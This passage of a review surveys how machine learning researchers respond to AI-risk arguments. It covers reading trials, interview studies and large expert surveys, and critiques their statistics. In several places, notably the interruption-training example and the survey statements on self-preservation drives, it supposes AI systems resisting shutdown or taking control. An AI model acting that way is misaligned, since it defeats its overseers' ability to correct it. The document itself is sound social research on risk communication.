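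The next reading was the introduction and first three posts of "More is Different for AI" by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley. *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* begins with an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who showed that a large enough change in quantity can produce a change in kind. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) restates his conclusion that systems will often gain abilities nobody designed, simply by getting bigger, and defends thought experiments as one guide to such systems. He discusses danger mostly in the last post.

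Participants then turned to the first 37 minutes of a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a review of the report behind the talk, describes the report's aim as evaluating the argument that misaligned, power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe before 2070. Carlsmith splits this claim into premises and gives each a rough probability. Five premises at 70% each, for example, would make the conclusion about 17% likely. Sceptics can see which premises they disagree with, but they have to estimate probabilities for events that have never happened.

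Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explains in an essay why training might produce a system with the wrong aims. She compares people to an eight-year-old who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are honest, some only want to please the child, and some have plans of their own, but all may do well in the interview.

Paul Christiano, a machine learning researcher, surveys research directions in a 2019 talk. The next item was the talk Gates had given at Stanford, without the questions at the end. *Risks from advanced AI June 2022* (2022) describes this talk as 23 minutes of basic arguments for existential risk, followed by the interview research. The last item was a short piece by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, in which a sceptic and an advocate debate whether alignment deserves separate research. Participants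 also received a short summary of forecasts, but did not rate it.

### How researchers rated them

The table shows the rough order Gates and Burns gave for each question, with 1 as the best. Pieces with the same number were about level.

| Piece | Position in the survey | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bowman | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
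| Schulman | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Russell | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Christiano | 5 | 4 | not placed | 4 |
| Cotra | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Carlsmith | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Gates and Burns combined the three questions and ranked Steinhardt first, followed by Gates and Bowman, then Schulman and Russell, then Cotra, and finally Carlsmith. Participants liked both Steinhardt's and Gates's readings, with mean ratings of 5.7 and 5.4 respectively.

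Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred material aimed at a machine learning audience, which tended to be more technical, less philosophical and written by machine learning researchers. They added that effective altruists generally like the pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, which Gates and Burns also think are great. They therefore wanted more short technical primers, published papers, and lists of problems that researchers could start on immediately. This advice is sensible and matches what interviewees open to alignment work had asked for.

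Two of the eight pieces don't fit the conclusion about authorship. Gates came second though he is not a machine learning researcher, and Christiano came sixth though he is one. Christiano's talk was for an effective altruism audience, which may matter more than his profession. With so few pieces, two exceptions leave little of a pattern.

In written comments, participants repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk or fear, and they wanted the readings to be "realistic" and not "speculative". Some of the 2022 interviewees had likewise wanted to see problems in current systems before working on alignment.

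But participants didn't dislike all speculation, since the piece they liked best includes a defence of thought experiments. Perhaps they were more patient with Steinhardt because he started with examples of things that had already happened. A commenter suggested that people find an idea deep when it comes from someone they respect and "speculative" when it comes from a stranger. Gates agreed that status and perceived expertise seemed important. The commenter proposed repeating the study with the authors' names swapped, but Gates doubted they would have the time, money or access to researchers to do it. Swapping names would also mean deceiving participants, many of whom could probably recognise the texts anyway.

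### Telling first place from second

Gates and Burns published averages and distributions without a statistical test. A commenter tested the 0.3-point gap between the average liking ratings for Steinhardt and Gates, assuming 29 ratings for each and a standard error of 0.2 for each average. The standard error measures how much an average would typically vary from one sample of this size to another.

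The standard error of the gap is the square root of 0.2² + 0.2², or about 0.28. Dividing 0.3 by 0.28 gives a t-score of 1.06. With 56 degrees of freedom (58 ratings minus the two estimated means), the p-value is about 0.29. So if researchers in general liked the two pieces equally, a sample of this size would show a gap at least this large about 29% of the time. The trial therefore doesn't establish that researchers prefer the first-place piece to the second. Even the unrounded values most favourable to a real difference would give a p-value of about 0.06.

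The commenter's test treats the 58 ratings as coming from 58 different people, although the same people rated both pieces. Suppose four people rate one text 7, 6, 5 and 4, and rate another 6, 5, 4 and 3, respectively. The commenter's method gives a p-value of about 0.3 because the two sets of ratings overlap. But each person rated the first text exactly one point higher. The sets overlap only because some people gave higher ratings to both texts.

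A paired test avoids this by using the difference between each person's two ratings. If the ratings have a correlation of *r*, the standard error of the gap is the square root of 0.08 − 0.08*r*. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.2 and the p-value falls to about 0.15. The p-value drops below 0.05 only if the correlation is above about 0.73, which would be high for two such different pieces. So a paired test would probably not find a significant difference between the ratings of Steinhardt and Gates either.

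Larger gaps are more trustworthy. If the other pieces have similar standard errors, a gap of about 0.6 points would be significant under the commenter's method. But eight pieces make 28 pairs, and one or two of those would pass this test by chance even if researchers liked all eight pieces equally. Correcting for that raises the required gap to about 0.9 points. Carlsmith's last place may well still be significant after this correction, but the order in the middle of the table probably wouldn't be.

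Gates considered a more complete analysis but couldn't work out how to handle three ratings from each person for each piece, and settled for summary statistics. The commenter suggested averaging each person's three ratings, which is reasonable if the comparison is then made within each person. But averaging assumes that liking, agreement and informativeness are worth combining, and someone can find a text informative because they disagree with it.

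### Order, names and format

Everyone read the pieces in the same order, so the ratings also reflect what people had just read. Carlsmith's piece came directly after Steinhardt's and may have been rated lower by comparison. It was also the first to argue at length that AI could end in catastrophe. By the time participants reached Gates's talk, they had spent at least two hours on the subject, so the arguments were familiar and perhaps seemed less strange. One commenter expected that reading Carlsmith first or last would change responses to the other pieces too.

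Fatigue doesn't explain the ranking, since the Gates reading came near the end and did well. But the order could account for some of the gap between the Carlsmith reading and the rest. The survey could easily have balanced the order: with seven blocks of reading and 28 participants, each block could have come in each position four times.

Gates also asked participants to rate Gates's own talk before paying them for the survey. Gates thought participants knew this and could tell that Gates and Burns supported safety work, but guessed that it made little difference because people were happy to be critical in their comments. This is somewhat reassuring, but people who freely criticise a text may still rate it half a point higher when its author will read the rating, which is more than the gap between Gates's and Steinhardt's ratings.

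Three of the pieces were talks, and participants could choose between the video and a transcript. The talks ranked second, sixth and last, so format alone doesn't explain much, though it may have affected how much of each piece people took in. The survey allowed 30 minutes for Carlsmith's 37-minute talk and 45 minutes for Gates's 48-minute talk. Gates assumed that most people played the videos faster than normal, but had no data on how much they watched, and participants could rate a talk without finishing it.

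The pieces differ in what they claim as well as in how they are written. One commenter thought Cotra's and Carlsmith's might be the most direct about existential risk. If researchers dislike these two pieces, the reason could be the style, the conclusion or the unfamiliar names, and each would call for a different remedy. A technical primer could fix the style while leaving researchers just as unwilling to accept the conclusion. To isolate the effect of style, someone would have to write the same argument in two styles and randomly give each researcher one of them.

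### Liking a text and being persuaded by it

The most serious objection to the trial is that it may have favored texts that avoid AI risk. Commenters pointed out that Steinhardt says little about the subject, and that an article on an unrelated topic could have won. One thought that a typical researcher would read his posts and carry on as before, but would at least learn from Gates's talk that alignment is a real field and what its main arguments are.

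Suppose ten researchers read a mild text and all rate it 6, while their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe stays at 2%. Ten others read a blunt text. Seven of them rate it 3 and don't change their estimate, while three rate it 6 and raise their estimate from 2% to 10%. The mild text has the higher average rating, 6 compared with 3.9, but only the blunt text has persuaded anyone. The ratings also wouldn't measure any harm from the blunt text, such as the seven deciding never to read about the subject again.

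Gates largely accepted the point about content, agreeing that the pieces differ in more than presentation and that the post should have made more of this. They also said there was no data on what researchers think after reading different kinds of material, and that other hypotheses were possible. For Gates, a lot depends on the unsettled question of how far researchers need to think in terms of existential risk to make useful progress on alignment. If they don't need to, a text that gets them working on robustness or interpretability is useful even if it never mentions extinction.

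Gates's own talk spends 23 minutes on existential risk and still came second in the ratings, which is some evidence against the idea that researchers only like texts that avoid discussing catastrophe. The talk then reports what other machine learning researchers said about the same arguments, including their objections, so participants could see that Gates had listened to people like them. They may have enjoyed that half more, but the rating at least shows that a text can discuss catastrophe openly without putting these readers off.

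Starting gently could also help, because a researcher who has thought about how larger systems behave unexpectedly may take the argument about catastrophe more seriously a few months later, or come up with it unaided. Another commenter was alarmed by this strategy and worried about choosing arguments because they convince people rather than because they are true. The trial can't show whether the gentle approach works, since it had no later follow-up like the one Gates sent to interviewees that July.

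### What came after the pilot

Gates said there was a good chance of further testing but that funding was uncertain. No larger version seems to have followed. Field later repeated the finding about technical material in a passage on Gates's interviews with around 100 experts, which makes it look better supported than it is, because it comes from only these 28 or so people. Field also noted that data on which safety arguments experts find plausible were still lacking in 2025.

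Gates later founded Arkose, whose reading list, *AI Safety Papers*, consists largely of technical papers. It includes *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which Gates had especially wanted to test because it was written for machine learning researchers. The list follows the pilot's advice, but nobody appears to have compared it with other material.

Noah C. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, asked people in a pilot whether reading had changed their concern. His participants, who don't appear to have been machine learning researchers, spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards 79% said they were more concerned, including 21% who were much more concerned. These figures are probably too high, because people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer its author wants. Still, his question measures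 persuasion more directly than any of the three that Gates and Burns asked, and adding it to their survey would have taken each participant a few seconds per text.

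## Other interviews and first-hand reports

Nobody appears to have repeated Gates's 2022 study with another interviewer, but several people have discussed AI risk with researchers or other groups in their own way. If they noticed the same things Gates did, the 2022 results are less likely to be due to Gates's manner or script.

### A doctoral student's conversations

Over several years, Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, talked about AI safety with 100 to 200 academics, most of them doctoral students. His count, given in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022), includes short chats, long discussions, talks and group meetings. He also stood beside a poster inviting questions at two events for European doctoral students.

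He did better when he opened with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of finding out what goes on inside a trained system. People were less likely to take him seriously when he opened with extinction. He also had success asking people to consider how good GPT-3 was, imagine a similar system ten years later, and think about what could go wrong if nobody understood it. Explaining why some people worry worked better than trying to convince anyone. Suggesting projects close to the listener's own research also helped, such as reward design for someone in reinforcement learning.

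Hobbhahn's advice was about order and tone, and he still discussed extinction. When a commenter asked whether mentioning "catastrophic outcomes" on his poster counted as alarmism, he replied that many conversations did reach the subject, but usually after about 30 minutes on other things. He thought it more persuasive to call the arguments plausible and the experts uncertain than to announce "We're all gonna die". Gates's script had a similar order.

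Postdoctoral researchers and professors were the most dismissive, although Hobbhahn had talked to only a handful of professors and some of those were intrigued. He suggested this was because their status depended on their current field, he was junior to them, and they had seen earlier waves of AI hype collapse. If they dismissed him because he was junior, a famous colleague could persuade them with the same argument, but if they had learned to distrust hype, they might wait for results no matter who made the argument.

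Hobbhahn also found that doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers took papers seriously, even without peer review, but tended not to take blog posts seriously. Many people knew that working on safety could leave them with fewer publications and less respect. They were often more eager to describe their existing research as safety work than to change it much.

Hobbhahn published no transcripts or counts, so nobody can check his impressions or turn them into rates. His account is still useful for suggesting what to try, and one intrigued professor is enough to show that professors can be interested. He also tried different openings, which Gates's script didn't allow, but other things changed over the same years. Suppose he opened with extinction for 40 people in 2019 and interested 12, then opened with a technical problem for 60 people in 2022 and interested 36. The technical opening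 would seem twice as good, at 60% against 30%, but the figures would be the same if the opening made no difference and people had become twice as receptive after seeing GPT-3.

Hobbhahn found that the conversations got much easier over time, and thought that advances in AI, a better pitch and his greater seniority could all have contributed. He could have separated the effect of his pitch from the other two by choosing his opening at random before each conversation and recording the response.

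He also found that people rarely changed what they did, even when they agreed that AI safety was a very big problem and knew how they could contribute. In a later review of the post, he guessed that "probably still less than 1 in 10" made a meaningful change. He had spent the preceding year talking more to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, so his guess is mostly not about academics. It is lower than the 15% of Gates's interviewees who reported a new action, but Hobbhahn was guessing about a different audience and counting only meaningful changes.

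*AI Safety* (2024), a blog post, describes such a conversation from the sceptic's side. The blogger, who had had little exposure to the arguments, answered an invitation to people who had heard some of them but didn't see how AI could seize control from humanity. The blogger thought the format was great, remained sceptical and wanted to learn more. This is only one person, but the computational neuroscientist whom Gates interviewed reacted in much the same way. An interviewer who judged by mood would probably have counted both conversations as successes.

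### Sceptics inside effective altruism

Lukas Trötzmüller, who later wrote the interactive walkthrough of the arguments, interviewed 22 effective altruists in 2022 for *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (Trötzmüller, 2022). He recruited them through the movement's online groups, inviting people who thought concerns about advanced AI were overblown. He first asked respondents whether general AI could plausibly lead to human extinction without deliberate misuse, and whether effective altruism overrated AI safety. He interviewed only those who answered no to the first question or yes to the second, so some interviewees thought extinction was plausible but that the risk got too much attention.

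Trötzmüller wanted a wide range of objections and didn't count how often each came up. Several resembled the machine learning researchers' objections. One interviewee argued that the success of statistical learning doesn't show that AGI is near, because some unknown ingredient is missing and nobody is any closer to finding it. Another wanted examples instead of big arguments, and asked, "Which AI things already went wrong?"

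One interviewee had a more technical objection to the instrumental-incentive argument. Machine learning systems learn from the scores they get in training, and developers can leave out any run in which someone switches the system off. Suppose a system earns 10 points in each completed run, and someone interrupts half of the runs. If interrupted runs count as zero, a system that learns to prevent interruptions doubles its average from 5 to 10. If developers discard those runs, the average is 10 either way, and training doesn't reward resisting. This is a good reply for systems that learn only by trial and error. It is weaker for a system that can plan, which may work out that it can't finish a task while switched off, even if training never taught it that.

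Other objections were about the people making the arguments. One interviewee thought the AI safety community looked like a cult around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and another was suspicious of researchers who say their own problem is the most important one. Gates's interviewees were less likely to raise such objections, because they were talking to a member of that community and, in most cases, didn't know the field existed.

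The interviews can't show how common any objection is among machine learning researchers, or whether an argument would overcome it. More than half of the interviewees did not work with AI professionally, and only a quarter did so as more than a small part of their job. Most had spent at least ten hours on AI safety and were still sceptical, but Trötzmüller's screening excluded most of the people whom such exposure had persuaded, so this doesn't show that exposure fails to persuade people.

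### People who already work on AI risk

For *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, contacted researchers it knew, or knew of, at AI labs, safety organisations and universities. All the interviewees were concerned about AI risk and spent at least some of their working time on reducing it. The core questions covered their work, how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, the evidence they found most convincing, and the overall state of the evidence. Most of the interview time went on the question about convincing evidence.

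Jacob Hilton, a theorist at the Alignment Research Center, put the probability of extinction at 1–10%. According to AI Impacts' *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence*, the general argument that AI will become very powerful persuaded him most, and he gave less weight to specific stories about what would go wrong. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous associate professor on the alignment team of a major AI lab put extinction at 25% but permanent human disempowerment at 85%, so a question about extinction alone would miss most of what worries the professor.

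AI Impacts warned that its interviewees had an incentive to see the evidence as strong, and that readers should treat the interviews as a case for AI risk claims, not as an unbiased review. The interviews may also be less useful for outreach, because the reasons people give for a belief after years of working on the subject may not be the reasons they adopted it, and may not persuade someone with a different background.

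*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), published by the safety research nonprofit FAR AI, reports interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked them what the first human-level AI would look like, whether and how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, what could prevent one, which research would help most, and what mistakes the AI safety community had made. He looked for people who were senior, varied and easy to reach. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an old and influential safety organisation that several interviewees criticised.

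Seven of the 17 interviewees accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes control of the world, and two explicitly rejected it. McLean didn't raise every view with everyone, so the acceptance rate isn't necessarily 41%. Each count is the minimum number of people who held the view and thought it worth mentioning.

Some of these experts doubted the arguments that recruiters had been using. Alex Turner thought that language models had undermined the picture of AI as a genie that misreads every request, because with a short instruction "it'll do the thing you had in mind usually". His objection to the misspecified-objective argument comes from inside the field and is based on systems that Gates's interviewees had not seen. Jamie Bernardi argued that if an AI does seek power, it may do so because it learned to from humans, not because power helps with almost any goal. On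 his view, the danger that the instrumental-incentive argument describes could be real even if its reasoning is wrong.

Nine of the 17 thought the field relied too much on long theoretical arguments that had little connection to experiments. Six thought it communicated badly, but they disagreed about how. Four complained of views that were too extreme or strange, while David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, thought people were too afraid of sensational phrases such as "AI might take over", which get attention. Krueger's advice is the opposite of Hobbhahn's, but both could be right if Krueger had the public in mind and Hobbhahn was talking to doctoral students at a poster.

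Everyone McLean interviewed was already at least partly convinced, so his interviews can't show which arguments persuade sceptics. But they show that a machine learning researcher who rejects the takeover story, or finds the theory too abstract, may agree with some of the people trying to recruit them.

### Automated AI research, 2025

The most relevant later interviews come from Severin Field, who had also run the 2025 survey. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report 25 interviews from August and September 2025, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They asked whether AI would come to do AI research itself, how companies would use such systems, and what risks and rules might follow. An intelligence explosion is a scenario in which AI develops better AI, which does the same again faster, until the process no longer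 needs people.

The interviewers invited 182 researchers, and 25 (about 14%) agreed to take part. Seven of the 25 worked at the leading AI companies, four had left those companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits. The interviewers found seven through a search for papers on the topic, eight through related conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and other participants' recommendations.

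Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, in 18 transcripts, was that it would speed up every other danger. In 17, participants feared that society would be unable to adapt in time. The abstract lists concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, but it appears in only six transcripts by the paper's count. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, although 16 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, such as limits on computing power.

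The figure of 20 in 25 is best read as the view of people close to the subject in late 2025, not as evidence that the argument persuades 80% of machine learning researchers. The interviewees had written papers on self-improving AI or been recommended by colleagues for having thought deeply about it, and such people have mostly formed a view already. The interviewers gave definitions and asked for opinions, but didn't try to measure whether the conversation changed those opinions. Field worked out the themes alone, and Claude, Anthropic's AI system, sorted each person's positions for the charts.

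The interviews are more informative about why company and academic researchers react differently. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said that their employers encouraged discussion of such scenarios, but a doctoral student said that an academic who raised them risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If that is typical, some academics may say less than they believe, and an argument that persuades them in private may get no support in a seminar.

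One former company researcher thought the difference came from experience, since people inside the labs had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Others pointed out that believers tend to leave academia for these companies, and that companies have investors to impress. The four people who had left the companies held mixed views about the path, which fits either explanation. A better test would be to ask researchers before they join a company and again two years later.

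Field and colleagues also asked what evidence would change people's minds, and got answers in 22 of the 25 interviews. Eight mentioned AI's coding ability, often pointing to the length of task that AI can complete alone, and five mentioned demonstrations such as discovering a new algorithm. The question is useful in any such interview because the interviewer can return after a milestone is reached and check whether the person's view has changed.

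### Arguments on a podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025; revised September 2026) studies why people disagree by comparing the arguments they make in public. It analyses the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released from April 2018 to March 2026, which include many long interviews about AI.

A group of language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them. Each premise could be a claim about current facts, a forecast, a definition, a causal claim, or a value judgment. The models also filled in unstated premises. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments and identified the root of each disagreement, meaning a difference that would remain even if the two sides settled the others.

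Suppose one guest says that AI will improve slowly, so companies will have time to test it, and another says that it will improve quickly, so they won't. They disagree about testing time only because they disagree about speed, so resolving the disagreement about speed would resolve both.

Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker gave 9,182 pairs, 82% of which were contradictory. In the average contradictory pair, claims about causes made up 40.1% of the roots of the disagreement, forecasts 25.7%, current facts 19.0% and value judgments 11.1%, leaving about 4% for definitions. Causal claims and forecasts made up a much larger share of the roots than of the premises, while facts and value judgments made up a smaller share.

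Pessimists most often said that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Optimists most often said that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Other optimists argued that AI lacks harmful drives because people, not evolution, design it. This doesn't fully answer the instrumental-incentive argument, which doesn't depend on such drives.

One host invited the guests for all 364 appearances in the sample, so the percentages describe a well-known debate more than the field of machine learning. Two reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and raised a reservation about only four, which suggests the extraction is reliable. The low figure for values is less reliable because guests left 42.5% of their value judgments unstated. If a model fills those gaps with something like "human extinction is bad," both sides will appear to agree,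 even though they could still differ over how much progress to give up for a small reduction in risk.

Gates had suspected that values matter. In a comment, *Do you plan on doing any research into the cruxes of disagreement*, Gates wasn't surprised that AI researchers and effective altruists set different priorities, because they probably have different goals. Forecasts and values could both matter, since someone may believe in the danger because of their forecasts but act on it only if doing so fits their goals.

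If forecasts and causes are the main problem, better evidence should help, but discussing existing evidence may not. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 concerned experts and sceptics. Most of the sceptics were forecasters with excellent records. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Few machine learning researchers will ever spend as long on the question as these participants did, yet Koçak and colleagues note that the project's months of structured discussion led to little convergence.

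### What recurs

The table lists findings that more than one of these interviewers reported, including Gates in 2022, with the main evidence on the other side.

| Finding | Reported by | Contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People who expect very capable AI soon take the risk more seriously | Gates, Hobbhahn | About a third of Gates's interviewees who ruled out AGI still accepted each argument |
| Listeners want technical detail or real examples | Gates, Hobbhahn, Trötzmüller | The reading that researchers liked best in Gates and Burns's trial included a defence of thought experiments |
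| Alarm puts people off | Hobbhahn, some of McLean's experts | Krueger favoured stronger language |
| Misuse seems a bigger problem than misalignment | Gates, Hobbhahn | Most of Field and colleagues' participants ranked automated AI research among the worst risks |
| Agreement seldom leads to a change in work | Gates, Hobbhahn | None of the other interviewers followed people up |
| Raising the subject can harm an academic's standing | Hobbhahn, Field and colleagues | Academics in Gates's sample accepted the arguments about as often as people in industry |

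These reports are not fully independent. Gates helped with Trötzmüller's walkthrough and commented on drafts of McLean's report, and McLean interviewed Krueger before Krueger wrote the 2026 paper with Field. Most of the interviewers were also worried about AI risk, so they may share a blind spot. When a researcher calls an argument too speculative, a worried interviewer may hear a request for better evidence, while a sceptical one might hear that the argument is bad. The finding that researchers want more technical detail is the most likely to depend on the interviewer's view.

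Only Hobbhahn found senior academics more dismissive, and only Gates linked acceptance to the rank of a person's university. Only Field and colleagues, who interviewed seven current company researchers and nine academics, found a divide between the leading companies and universities. This finding has the most support of the three because participants on both sides described the divide themselves, so it doesn't depend on a statistical test. A larger sample could still show that the divide mostly reflects who chooses to work where.

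## What larger surveys show

Gates interviewed 97 people, and most later interviewers talked to fewer than 30. Other groups have surveyed hundreds or thousands of researchers, and their results can be used to check three of the interviewers' findings. In the interviews, researchers seemed split on the misspecified-objective argument, those who knew the subject seemed more likely to accept it, and researchers seemed to expect AGI before accepting the argument.

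### Field's survey of 111 experts

To write this survey, Field used Claude to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, then reworded the top nine as statements that people could rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". An objection that few people raised with Gates was therefore unlikely to appear in the survey.

Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, along with about 100 doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work. About 10% replied. The paper gives a breakdown by occupation for all 111 respondents, but its percentages fit 86 people: 57 academics, 14 in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, which probably explains the difference. Field's claims about safety researchers are therefore based on about eight people, most of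 them from one fellowship.

A third of respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 2% knew as little about logistic regression, a basic statistical method. But 43% knew as little about empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in learning theory, so some of the ignorance may just reflect how specialised researchers are. Even so, alignment had become better known since early 2022, when 41% of Gates's interviewees had heard of it.

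| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% |
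| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |

The statement about self-preservation is the closest to the instrumental-incentive argument, which 60% of Gates's interviewees accepted at some point. But the statement describes a drive that emerges "spontaneously", which sounds like an instinct, and the argument doesn't depend on one. No statement on the list corresponds closely to the misspecified-objective argument.

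Field concluded that experts fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The answers lean that way, but not strongly. Since 77% wanted researchers to be concerned and 43% called the risks overstated, at least 20% must have said both. These views are compatible, because a person can take a danger seriously and still think that others exaggerate it.

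### Four short readings

After the first round of ratings, each person read one of four randomly assigned passages and rated the statements again. One was an excerpt from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", which Gates and Burns had also used. Another came from Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning mostly about other technologies. A third came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a vivid story about the near future. The control, a WIRED article on blocking malicious uses of AI, avoids the topics of AGI and extinction.

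Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but no passage had a significant effect. They found Russell's passage the most convincing. Some objected to extrapolation from graphs, much as the computational neuroscientist had when talking to Gates, and one complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Field took the small shifts as a sign that experts have robust worldviews. That may be true, but the study was too small to show it. With 87 people and four passages, about 22 people read each one. If individual shifts had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the five-point scale, a passage would have to move its readers about 0.7 points more than the control did for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few people change their opinion that much after five minutes of reading, particularly when they have just written it down.

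These results are also hard to compare with the 51% of Gates's interviewees who reported a lasting effect, since Gates didn't ask which way their views had moved.

### Why familiarity may not cause concern

Among respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less with that statement (correlation −0.30) and with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks (−0.23). Field suggested that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, and that communication should therefore start with basic concepts.

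The link between knowing the safety terms and holding these beliefs is weaker than Field's chart suggests. The chart marks correlations of about 0.1 as significant, which would take several hundred respondents. P-values elsewhere in the paper imply about 80 answers behind each correlation, and with that many, only three or four of the chart's 15 correlations would pass the usual significance test. Knowing about the alignment problem, the best known of the safety terms, was almost unrelated to any of the beliefs. None of the terms correlated much with whether people thought researchers should be concerned.

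The safety researchers alone could produce much of the link between knowing the term "scalable oversight" and disagreeing that we can always turn AIs off. Suppose that 70 other researchers answer, that 10 of them know the term, and that 40% agree with the statement whether or not they know it. Adding eight safety researchers who all know the term and all disagree lowers agreement among people who know it to 4 in 18, or 22%, while agreement among the rest stays at 40%. That gap is about two thirds the size of the one Field found. The assumption about the safety researchers is realistic, since those in the survey gave the statement an average rating of 1.29, where 1 means "strongly disagree".

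Even among other researchers, the causation could run the other way, because people worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Expecting AGI soon may also lead someone to both read more and worry more. Trötzmüller's well-informed sceptics show that learning more doesn't always persuade people.

A larger sample has the same problem. AI Impacts, which runs the largest series of surveys of conference authors, asked respondents in 2022 how much they had thought about human-level AI. According to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, those who had thought about it more considered extinction more likely and wanted more safety research. Similarly, Gates's interviewees were slightly more likely to accept the misspecified-objective argument if they had heard of alignment. The association is probably real, but finding its cause would take an experiment. For example,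 someone could give a short course on alignment to a randomly chosen half of a group of researchers, then survey everyone a few months later. Field's readings were a very small version of this, and they had no clear effect.

### Most researchers call the problem important

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked conference authors whether Russell's version of the argument points at an important problem. The survey presents the argument in a passage adapted from the same essay that Field excerpted. In it, Russell sets aside machine consciousness, combines the misspecified-objective and instrumental-incentive arguments, and concludes that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

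*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) reports that 70% of respondents to the 2016 survey called the problem important, including 39% who called it very important or among the most important in the field. In the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022), these figures were 82% and 58%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024) reports that 54% of respondents to the much larger 2023 survey called the problem very important or among the most important.

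The 82% is far above the 58% of Gates's interviewees who called the misspecified-objective argument valid, although AI Impacts ran its survey only a few months later. Part of the difference comes from the wording. Gates's question included a claim about danger, while AI Impacts asked only whether there was an important problem. AI Impacts also gave respondents three answers that meant yes and two that meant no, and showed them the argument attributed to a famous textbook author, with no reply from a sceptic. Because the passage combines two arguments, it isn't a clean test of either.

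When AI Impacts asked about concern instead, agreement fell. In December 2024, 46% of respondents thought a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. So researchers are divided, as the interviews found, but mainly about how much harm the problem will do. Only 4% of the 2022 respondents said it was not a real problem.

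Researchers can also call a problem important without giving it priority. In 2016, 63% of respondents thought work on Russell's problem was less valuable at the time than work on other problems in AI. By 2022 this had fallen to 40%, but only 27% thought it more valuable. Many of Gates's interviewees likewise accepted the argument but left the work to others.

### When researchers expect human-level AI

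AI Impacts also asks when there will be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gives this a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
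| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026, when its answers were more than 18 months old. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reported a separate survey from late 2019, which used a slightly looser definition (every or almost every task) and produced a forecast of 2060. Forecasts therefore hardly changed for six years, then moved 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Gates did the interviews just before this change.

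These dates are the years by which researchers' average probability of human-level AI reaches 50%, which can differ from the years by which half of researchers expect it. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, each respondent gives a few pairs of years and probabilities, and the analysts fit a curve to each person's answers before averaging the curves. If three researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2042 at 90%, 40% and 20%, the average is 50%, so 2042 becomes the headline date, although two of the three think it will probably come later.

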